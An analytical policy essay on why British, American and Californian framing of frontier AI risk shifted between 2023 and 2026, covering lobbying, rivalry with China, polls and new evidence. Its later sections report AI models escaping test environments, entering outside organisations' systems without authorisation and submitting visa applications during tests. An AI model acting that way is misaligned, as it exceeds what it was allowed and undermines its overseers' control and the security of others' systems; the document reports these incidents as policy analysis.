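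Ministers found it easier to act through a bill on cybersecurity. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, they said they would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI. The risks they named included "loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control.

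Days later the government proposed a new clause for the bill. Elle Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the law could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and punish a refusal. Smith opposed the clause and thought Parliament had far too little time to examine it, so this is a critic's reading of its reach. Even on a narrower reading, Labour was using a security law to seek some of the powers that people had expected from its AI bill.

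MPs did not think this was enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had a Labour majority, reported on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It pointed out that the institute was not a regulator and could not count on seeing a model before release, hearing about incidents or getting a company to act when the two disagreed about safety. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models or stop a dangerous release. Kyle's February 2024 proposal to require companies to share their test data would have begun to address one of them.

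By December the government wanted international agreement on safeguards before it introduced a dedicated British law, and planned to seek that agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December, nearly two years and five months after the King's Speech, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a frontier AI law. He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). His position is hard to reconcile with the clause Smith described, unless ministers meant to use it only for suppliers to essential services.

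Reynolds feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law. Officials similarly worried that the institute might lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between the EU and Britain, it would account for only four releases in every hundred. However, companies might be more willing to skip Britain because it is a much smaller market than the EU.

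Relying on goodwill also showed its limits that autumn. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Britain had spent nearly two years avoiding a frontier AI law and had passed none that could have provoked the request.

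## Do industry pressure, rivalry with China or public opinion explain the shift better?

Industry pressure, rivalry with China and public opinion could each have changed official framing without an election or new findings about risk. Industry pressure is the strongest of these explanations. It accounts for much of what the Trump administration did, but Trump had chosen his direction before most companies asked for it. Rivalry with China began before the shift, and public opinion in the United States and Britain did not move the way their governments did.

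### What the companies asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he proposed licences, tests before release and a new regulatory agency. He had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before, and several said his comments impressed them, according to Fortune (2023).

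Twenty-two months later OpenAI wanted nearly the opposite. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed a partnership with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that took part would be protected from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures that year and cited California's SB 1047 as an example of what Congress should override. That bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm.

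The table compares OpenAI with three other developers and with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The 2025 column draws on Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), Anthropic's submission (2025), and the summary by Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's submission.

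| Company | Position in 2023 | Main requests in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences and tests before release | A voluntary partnership and protection from state laws |
| Google | The head of Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction | A federal law overriding state rules on frontier models, and no liability for customers' misuse |
| Meta | Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed fears of extinction | No export controls on open-weight models |
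| Anthropic | Its chief executive signed the statement on extinction | Preserve the US institute, expand government testing and tighten controls on chip exports |
| a16z | Its co-founder Marc Andreessen called the fears a moral panic | Rules on harmful uses of AI, not on how companies develop models |

Much of what the Trump administration did in 2025 matches these requests. Lehane had suggested "reimagining" the US institute so that it would be a single point of contact for companies and would test foreign models for hidden malicious features. Less than three months later, the Commerce Department gave the renamed institute, CAISI, very similar duties. Only some of these duties were new, because Biden had already made the institute the main contact for voluntary testing.

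Industry pressure also fits what the administration kept and what it dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted the government to keep studying the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, and Google asked for more research partnerships on chemical and biological risks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit that the leading developers support, described managing national security and public safety risks as its main work. The government kept the voluntary tests and dropped compulsory reporting, which is roughly what a company would want if it took the dangers seriously but disliked binding requirements.

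Anthropic was a partial exception. It said the government should first build the capacity to gather evidence on whether AI systems posed critical national security risks, then require developers to test for those risks if the evidence showed they existed. It also reported that its newest model was better at supporting parts of biological weapons development.

The dates count against the theory that companies led and the government followed. Trump signed Executive Order 14179 seven weeks before OpenAI and Google sent their submissions. OpenAI's submission opened with a quotation from the order, and Google's quoted Vance. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and said that this was already beginning to change under the new administration.

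Submissions like these are also unreliable evidence of what companies believed, because their writers wanted to please the reader. Platformer compared Anthropic's use of national security language to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. It also reported that the word "safety" appeared only once in OpenAI's submission. The word appears at least three times, but Platformer was right that companies that had talked about safety in 2023 now talked mainly about security and competition.

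The White House reported in *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) that it had received more than 10,000 comments on the plan. MIRI, an American research nonprofit, argued in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* that AI threatens humanity's existence, a claim that officials left out of the plan. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. Anthropic may have influenced the plan, or it may have asked for things that officials already intended to do.

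The companies also did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI and Google both asked the federal government to override state laws. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation passed the House of Representatives in May 2025 but did not become law.

Trump's victory cannot explain OpenAI's change of position, because the company publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when the presidential election was still close. Google and Meta opposed it too. Supporting regulation in general is easier than supporting a bill with penalties, so OpenAI's views may have changed less than what it asked of governments. Abiri cites a Reuters report from May 2023, the month of Altman's testimony, that OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules there were too strict.

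### Campaign money and appointments

Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, far more than anyone else in the AI industry. But Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and supported SB 1047. If donations had determined the policy, the biggest donor should have got stricter rules on frontier AI.

Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, fit the theory better. They objected to Biden's approach to AI and endorsed Trump in July 2024, but by then the Republican platform contained Trump's promise to cancel Biden's order. After the election, Google, Meta and Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Those gifts may have bought access, but they came too late to affect the promise.

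Appointments probably mattered more. Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, who had just left a16z, as a senior policy adviser. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI. All three had worked among people who thought regulation was stifling start-ups. A month after the election, Martin Casado (2024), a partner at a16z, called in a Fortune commentary for AI policy based on evidence, "not existential angst", and the new White House advisers were sympathetic to that view.

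However, these appointees were in the White House because Trump had won. Their appointments help explain the details of the policy and how quickly officials wrote it, but the industry's influence came through the election, so it is not an alternative to the electoral explanation.

### Did industry promote the talk of extinction?

Some critics of the AI companies instead charge that industry was behind the alarm of 2023. AlgorithmWatch compares AI executives with the heads of American cigarette companies, who met in 1953 and agreed to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. It says AI executives found a better method by talking about the end of civilisation, which made discrimination and deepfakes look minor and implied that only the companies could control their own creations.

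AlgorithmWatch points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 actually paused. It adds that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. But it has no internal document or witness to establish the motive, which it infers from who stood to gain, and it thinks a secret agreement is unlikely. Officials may also have worried more in 2023 than in 2021 because the models had improved a great deal.

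Andreessen accused some of the same people of the reverse. In an essay that a16z published in June 2023, he borrowed a comparison from economics. Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from the ban. Andreessen thought some people warning about AI were sincere, while others hoped for rules that would protect them from competitors.

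AlgorithmWatch thinks the companies talked about extinction to escape regulation, while Andreessen thinks they did it to get regulation. What followed does not fit either motive well. Biden imposed reporting duties on the developers of the largest models and the EU adopted rules on systemic risk, and both applied mainly to the companies whose leaders had given the warnings. The licences Altman proposed, which might have kept out smaller competitors, never became law. This should lower confidence in any explanation in which the companies controlled the result, though they may still have had one of these motives, since a strategy can fail.

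One version of the industry theory covers both the rise and the fall of the language of catastrophe. It assumes that companies always want the lightest rules they can get. In 2023, when legislators seemed likely to act, a company might have asked for rules about future models, which would have had little effect on it at the time. By 2025 the president was offering no new rules, so companies had no reason to ask for any. This is plausible, and it would explain OpenAI's behaviour. But the companies' interests were the same in both years, so they cannot explain the change on their own. Something else must have changed, and in the United States that was largely who held office.

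It also treats the industry as more united than it was. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) coded 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, sentence by sentence, for signs of excessive faith in technology. The executives held a wide range of views. After the launch of ChatGPT they became more polarised and, on the whole, more enthusiastic about technology, which fits poorly with the idea that they set out together to frighten people.

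### DeepSeek and the race with China

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's order, which he had promised to do in 2023. Most American investors noticed R1 only on 27 January, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Trump called R1 a wake-up call, but he had signed Executive Order 14179 four days earlier. R1 also came too late to explain France's plans for the Paris summit or Labour's turn towards growth.

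Rivalry with China may have affected what came next. Trump did not mention China in the January order, yet by July his officials were describing all AI policy as a race. In March, Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that officials had made beating China a major priority. In the description of their podcast episode *The State of American AI Policy* (2025), Casado, Midha and Torenberg, all of a16z, list China's rapid progress among the things that changed the debate. They had wanted the change, so their account of its causes deserves some caution.

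Andreessen was already making this argument in June 2023, when Slashdot ran the headline *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers', Warns the Bigger Danger is China Gaining AI Dominance*. Platformer (whose author disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic) noted that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known. OpenAI wanted the right to train models on copyrighted material, and Meta wanted freedom to release open-weight models.

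DeepSeek's R1 provided more evidence about competition than about danger. Lehane thought it reasoned at best as well as several American models, and that it mattered because it showed how close the contest had become. Anthropic found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's bad intentions were obvious, but did not think the model had dangerous abilities yet. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it had a reason to criticise R1. Still, an official worried about misuse would have taken the finding as a reason to test more models, while one worried about losing a race could take R1 as a reason to remove rules.

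### Is the race a good reason to deregulate?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules in order to win the AI race. He argues that it makes sense only if three things are true:

- A technological lead lasts long enough to be worth having.
- Regulation slows innovation substantially.
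- Getting ahead without safeguards makes the country more secure overall.

He denies all three claims. The measured gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so he thinks any lead will be brief. He argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. He also expects deregulation to give the means of making biological weapons to people who could not otherwise get them and, in the longer term, to put uncontrollable systems into use.

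His point about innovation is the weakest, because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, and AI companies may respond differently from car makers. He also overstates his case when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" the use of advanced AI that nobody can control, since the evidence on loss of control does not support such a definite claim.

People who think the race is real draw the opposite conclusion from the shrinking gap. Lehane argued against burdensome state laws that Chinese companies would escape, because the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". A rule that delayed every American model by one month would erase a ninth of a nine-month lead, but half of a two-month lead.

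The main question is therefore how much a short lead is worth. If rivals copy every advance within months and nothing irreversible happens in between, a short lead is worth little, and Abiri is right that sacrificing safety for it is a bad trade. If AI systems begin to speed up their own development, a two-month lead could grow, and being first would matter much more. But loss of control is also most likely under those conditions, so they strengthen the case for safeguards as well as for speed.

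Anthropic accepted that the United States was in a race with China and argued that tighter controls on chip exports could make the American lead durable. It also wanted more government testing. A government can believe in the race and still keep oversight, as Biden's did when it warned about competitors but required companies to report their safety tests. Both administrations faced the same rival, so rivalry alone cannot explain why Trump ended that requirement.

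### Public opinion

American polls show no clear drop in concern about AI that politicians could have been following. In the summer of 2023, the Pew Research Center asked 11,201 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It found that 52 percent were more concerned and 10 percent were more excited. When Pew asked 5,023 adults the same question in June 2025, the figures were 50 and 10 percent. The two-point fall is too small to be sure that opinion had changed, while the government had gone from Biden's reporting rules to Trump's race for dominance between the two polls.

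British opinion moved in the opposite direction from government policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, asked people what would make them more comfortable with the use of AI. The share who chose laws and regulations rose from 62 percent in a survey of 4,010 people published in 2023 to 72 percent in a survey of 3,513 people conducted in late 2024. A few months later, ministers put off the binding rules that Labour had promised.

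None of these questions mentions catastrophe. Someone who worries about losing a job or being judged by an algorithm would count as concerned, so the polls cannot show how many people feared a pandemic or the loss of human control. They also don't measure how much people cared. Few American voters treated AI as a leading issue in 2024, so politicians of both parties could ignore the majority. The public therefore probably allowed the shift, though it did not ask for it.

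### What studies of political language can show

Researchers have also looked for causes in the wording of official texts. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 American statements and documents from government bodies, scientific organisations and the press. They marked passages using 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and noted which ones appeared together.

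They found two ways of treating AI as a security matter. The language of threat identifies an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional measures, while the language of risk describes conditions that could lead to harm and recommends precautions. Biden's Executive Order 14110 was mostly about risk, with regulation making up 20.3 percent of its codings and militarisation 1.6 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, regulation made up 3.3 percent and militarisation 10.7 percent. That report mentioned China 696 times, so American officials were writing about an AI contest with China more than five years before R1.

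The authors noticed that most of the threat language dated from Trump's first term and most of the risk language from Biden's, which would fit the electoral explanation. They rightly called the pattern inconclusive. Of the two texts they compared most closely, one is a Democratic president's order and the other came from a security commission during a Republican presidency, so the texts differ in both the president's party and the type of institution. A security commission would probably write about adversaries under any president. Separating the two influences would require many texts from the same kind of body under both presidents, but Trump issued few AI orders in his first term, and their framing is inconsistent. The documents also end in 2024, before the change that most needs explaining.

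Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Politicians Talk AI*, studied a larger set of texts, made up of speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. They used both close reading and software that detects patterns in language. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after the release of ChatGPT, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. Members of Congress emphasised defence, Singapore's politicians talked about innovation and jobs, and Europe's politicians talked about ethical governance.

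Speeches about AI increased in four legislatures at once, which points to a shared event rather than any one country's election and supports the view that ChatGPT opened a policy window in 2023. The differences between countries suggest that each fitted AI into its existing priorities. But more speeches need not mean new ideas. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's stories about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024 and that ChatGPT had little effect on them, according to *How the European Parliament Discussed AI* (2026), from the German research centre CAIS.

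Text analysis is good at showing when a change in language happened and who made it first, which can rule out some causes. Nothing that happened in 2025, for example, can explain a phrase that appeared in 2019. Text analysis is much weaker at identifying the actual cause, because an official who writes "security" may have read a test result, met a lobbyist or guessed what the new president wanted to hear. Pérez-Urbina similarly declined to make any claim about the effects of the executives' language, because establishing them would take extensive evidence from outside the texts. For governments, that evidence would include successive drafts, records of meetings with companies and testimony from the officials who chose the words.

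## Does new evidence move a government already in office?

In two American cases, a leader stayed in office while the evidence changed. California had the same governor throughout 2025, as findings about biological weapons grew more worrying. Donald Trump, who had cancelled Joe Biden's AI policy on his first day back, was still president in 2026 when new models proved unusually good at attacking computer systems. He responded with more government testing and a safety agreement with companies, but kept both voluntary.

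### California

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state bill on catastrophic harm from AI, and asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier AI. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June. Their advice stayed much the same between the two versions. They recommended that developers be more open, outsiders evaluate models, and companies report incidents.

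Their account of the danger did change. In the final version they wrote that evidence of models helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had grown even since the March draft, as had concerns about loss of control. Anthropic had adopted its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 between the two versions.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He had vetoed an earlier bill the year before, and there had been no election in between. But SB 53 was much lighter than the vetoed bill, and he might have signed it on the evidence available in 2024. The case is good evidence that expert advisers revised their view within three months, but weaker evidence that the governor changed his.

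### The February report and Mythos

The second full International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, with more worrying findings on cyberattacks than the first. Thirty countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the EU, but the United States did not. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work, said American officials had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department, named in the 2025 edition, did not explain why.

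Officials may have objected to the findings, or they may have been avoiding international projects in general, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that they rejected the science. It suggests that a review by 100 experts was not enough to persuade the administration to endorse a warning.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the company's tests, the model found unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their systems, and said it was too dangerous to release to the public.

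Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound powerful. But claims about software flaws are easier to check than most claims about AI, because the people who maintain a program can inspect the code for the flaw. Federal officials also had reason to care whether the claims were true, since they run some of the systems an attacker would want to enter.

Officials knew about the model because Anthropic chose to disclose what it could do. Trump had revoked the Biden order that let the government require developers to report such results. A less candid company could have kept quiet, and the government might then have had nothing to respond to.

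### The order Trump did not sign in May

By May the White House had drafted an executive order on testing frontier models. Mythos partly inspired the order, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the American agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them.

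Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and AI executives had been invited to the Oval Office for the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House cancelled the event after technology figures lobbied against the order overnight. They included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, by then Trump's former "AI czar", who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to the American lead over China.

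Musk's part is surprising, given his earlier support for stricter rules. He also ran an AI company that the order would affect. Accounts of private lobbying depend on what participants choose to tell reporters, and Trump may have had doubts before anyone called him. But in public Trump gave the race with China as his reason, and he did not claim that the danger was smaller than his officials had thought.

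Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed a nearly identical order. The main change was that developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they planned to share it with other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the draft.

The difference matters to a company in a race. By CAISI's estimate, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months, or 240 days, behind the leading American models. If a review held up a release for its full length, it would use up

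90 ÷ 240 = 37.5 percent of that lead under the draft, or 30 ÷ 240 = 12.5 percent under the final order.

A review that ran alongside the company's own testing would cost less, so someone who agreed with the drafters about the danger could still have preferred 30 days to 90. But testers would have a third of the time to find out what a model could do.

The May draft already ruled out a licensing system, so the administration had abandoned the comparison with drug approval before the ceremony collapsed. The lobbyists were therefore not responsible for everything the order lacked.

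### What the June order covers

In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump first praised his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. He then acknowledged that advanced AI introduced "new national security considerations", and cited no model, test or study.

Most of the order concerns computer security. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening the defences of military and civilian government systems, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first.

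The part on frontier models had a deadline of 60 days and works in three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well an AI model can carry out cyber operations, and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government secrets, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, it can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
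3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure before the model spreads.

The arrangement resembles what Anthropic had already done with Mythos, except that the government gets access first. The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a company could offer much less time and still take part. It could also decline. Trump added that nothing in the section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

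Biden had based the reporting threshold for developers on computing power. A threshold based on measured ability reflects danger more directly, because a small model can be good at hacking and a huge one may be harmless. But outsiders cannot check whether a model has passed a classified threshold, whereas they could estimate whether it had passed Biden's.

The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Like earlier appeals to existing law, prosecution helps only after the damage is done, and it assumes that a person meant to commit the crime.

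Trump did not mention two of the main dangers raised at Bletchley: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI that escapes human control. The omission of biological weapons is striking because his action plan had covered them less than a year earlier. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a "covered frontier model" under a benchmark that measured only cyber abilities.

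CAISI's duties still covered biological and chemical weapons, and the new order did not cancel any of that work. But the president reserved his strongest instructions, with deadlines and the NSA in charge, for cyberattacks.

Cameron called the order a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. That describes the change in tone fairly but exaggerates the change in policy, since the 2025 plan had already proposed voluntary tests of frontier models for national-security risks. The order added a defined class of dangerous models, a period for reviewing them before release and a role for the intelligence agencies.

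Critics of the new order disagreed about whether it did too little or too much. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer, who had also criticised Biden's order, called the new order's voluntary nature a "continuing fiction" and feared that officials would use the order to gain control over other aspects of AI.

### A framework nobody outside could read

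The 60-day period ended on Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August, an official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework and would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official would not describe the framework's contents, and the White House had still not published it in September.

Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since its questions could show attackers what to try. The reason for also keeping secret the terms on which companies hand over their models is less clear. Without those terms, outsiders could not tell whether officials had widened the tests to include biological weapons or loss of control, what happened when a model did badly, or whether any company had refused.

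The administration had met its deadline almost to the day, so it was probably serious about the project. Even so, in mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation and consensus in Congress as hard to reach.

### The accord of 29 September

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had by then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got out of the environments meant to contain them.

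These incidents were far from catastrophic, and a model that gets out of a poorly secured test environment is not necessarily resisting its operators. But AI systems had now actually acted where nobody had authorised them to, which officials in 2023 could discuss only as a possibility. The June order emphasised prosecuting criminals, an approach poorly suited to these incidents because no person appears to have intended the break-ins.

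On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, along with Zuckerberg and Musk. The accord calls for four layers of protection at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
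- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all the others.

Two of the dangers missing from the June order are partly back. Biological and chemical risks are named, and the passage on alignment and unintended access is fairly close to Bletchley's wording on control. The companies may have supplied this language, so it is better evidence of what Trump was willing to sign than of what he believed.

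Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord imposes no legal duties, although its signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering this.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The New York Times reported the same day, Basu notes, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an internal team alone would not have been enough, and much will depend on how independent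 the auditors and board committees are.

The leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, Anthropic was disclosing a danger that the White House had left out of its June order.

### "Super Intelligence"

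On the day of the accord, Trump also signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, an order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order exempted old rules, contracts and grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump had proposed the name at the UN General Assembly a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

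Researchers and companies already used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, and people who fear human extinction usually have such a system in mind. Trump applied the word to everything that American law already defined as AI. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals people have set, such as a program that predicts late trains, which is now labeled "Super Intelligence" in a federal report.

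Trump's stated reason for the new name was a claim about evidence, that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the old term. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, he treated that progress as a promise of "limitless opportunities". The same progress had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos. Trump signed a document about controlling AI models on the same day as one that presented their growing power as purely good news, so the name alone would be a poor guide to how much precaution he would accept.

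Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's explanation that Trump wanted to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". If so, the order was a response to public worry and did not depend on any finding about risk. The new name would then be a poor choice, since it suggests the kind of AI that alarms people most. Trump seemed to notice this on 4 December, when he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

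Compliance was uneven. Giella found both terms on the State Department's page about its AI supply-chain initiative, and "AI" in half of the 12 project titles in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence". Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term.

### The task force and its deadlines

The administration continued to act after the accord. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" with senior officials from the defence department, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. Its purpose is to keep America ahead and protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

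The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's first case, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. One of the leaders was to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks.

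The task force also decided to ask the president's science advisers for a report on risk. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", a much broader scope than that of the June order. This changed the official framing, because in 2025 the administration had treated control of AI mainly as a research problem for the armed forces, and now it listed it as one of three risks to investigate. But the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

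By early December they had set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The deadline made one of the accord's voluntary promises closer to an instruction. Hashim and colleagues also write that a bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect make the administration's current approach official.

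If they are right, Thierer's suspicion in June was better founded than Sanders's complaint that the order did almost nothing. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute, which supports their view. Companies that need permits, contracts and export licences have good reasons to agree to such requests. But Sanders was right about the law, since the order sets no penalty for a company that refuses to submit a model. A system that depends on White House pressure could also disappear as soon as the president lost interest.

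### How much the evidence explains

The table sets the administration's main responses beside the newest evidence at the time.

| 2026 | New evidence | Response | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The second international report | The United States declined to sign | None |
| April to June | Anthropic's tests of Mythos | The order of 2 June | Cyberattacks |
| By late September | Test models entered outside systems | The accord of 29 September | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and unintended access |
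| October | A test model submitted visa applications | Demands for prompt reporting, and a planned report on risk | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models |
| By early December | New disclosures about encryption from OpenAI and Anthropic | The NSA urged "immediate" upgrades | Weaknesses in encryption |

The pattern is good evidence that findings can move a government already in office. Between April and June, the same president went from celebrating the end of Biden's rules to asking for access to dangerous models before their release. This shift would be unexpected if official concern changed only with elections.

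The June order is a more convincing example than the accord of new evidence moving a government already in office. It came five months before the congressional elections of 3 November. Trump signed the accord only five weeks before them, when many people were calling for limits on AI, and he may have wanted to be seen doing something. The incidents and the campaign both pushed him towards signing, and their effects are hard to separate.

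Another reading is that the administration responds only to evidence of a threat to national security. This fits the June order, which is almost entirely about cyberattacks, and explains why officials could ignore an international review and then act on one company's hacking tests. But biological weapons also threaten national security, and the president had issued no comparable order in response to the stronger evidence about them in 2025.

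Mythos probably had more influence because engineers could confirm the flaws it found, and because the systems at risk included the government's own. Researchers can't demonstrate the biological danger in the same way. They test substitute tasks instead, so a sceptical official can still doubt the results. The evidence dilemma is therefore worst for biological risk, where waiting for proof could lead to the most deaths.

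The autumn's events also count against a narrow version of the security reading. No enemy was involved when models left their test environments or applied for visas, yet the administration responded by asking for a report on control. It seems to have taken loss of control more seriously once there were incidents that a minister or an intelligence chief could picture.

Politics explains why the response was limited better than it explains when the response came. Between 21 May and 2 June the White House cut the review period by two-thirds after objections from people close to Trump, and Lennett's account mentions no new finding that would justify the cut. The bar on licensing stayed in place after Mythos, the escapes from test environments and the accord. Trump had promised since 2023 to remove Biden's rules, so he would have had to reverse himself to impose a similar duty.

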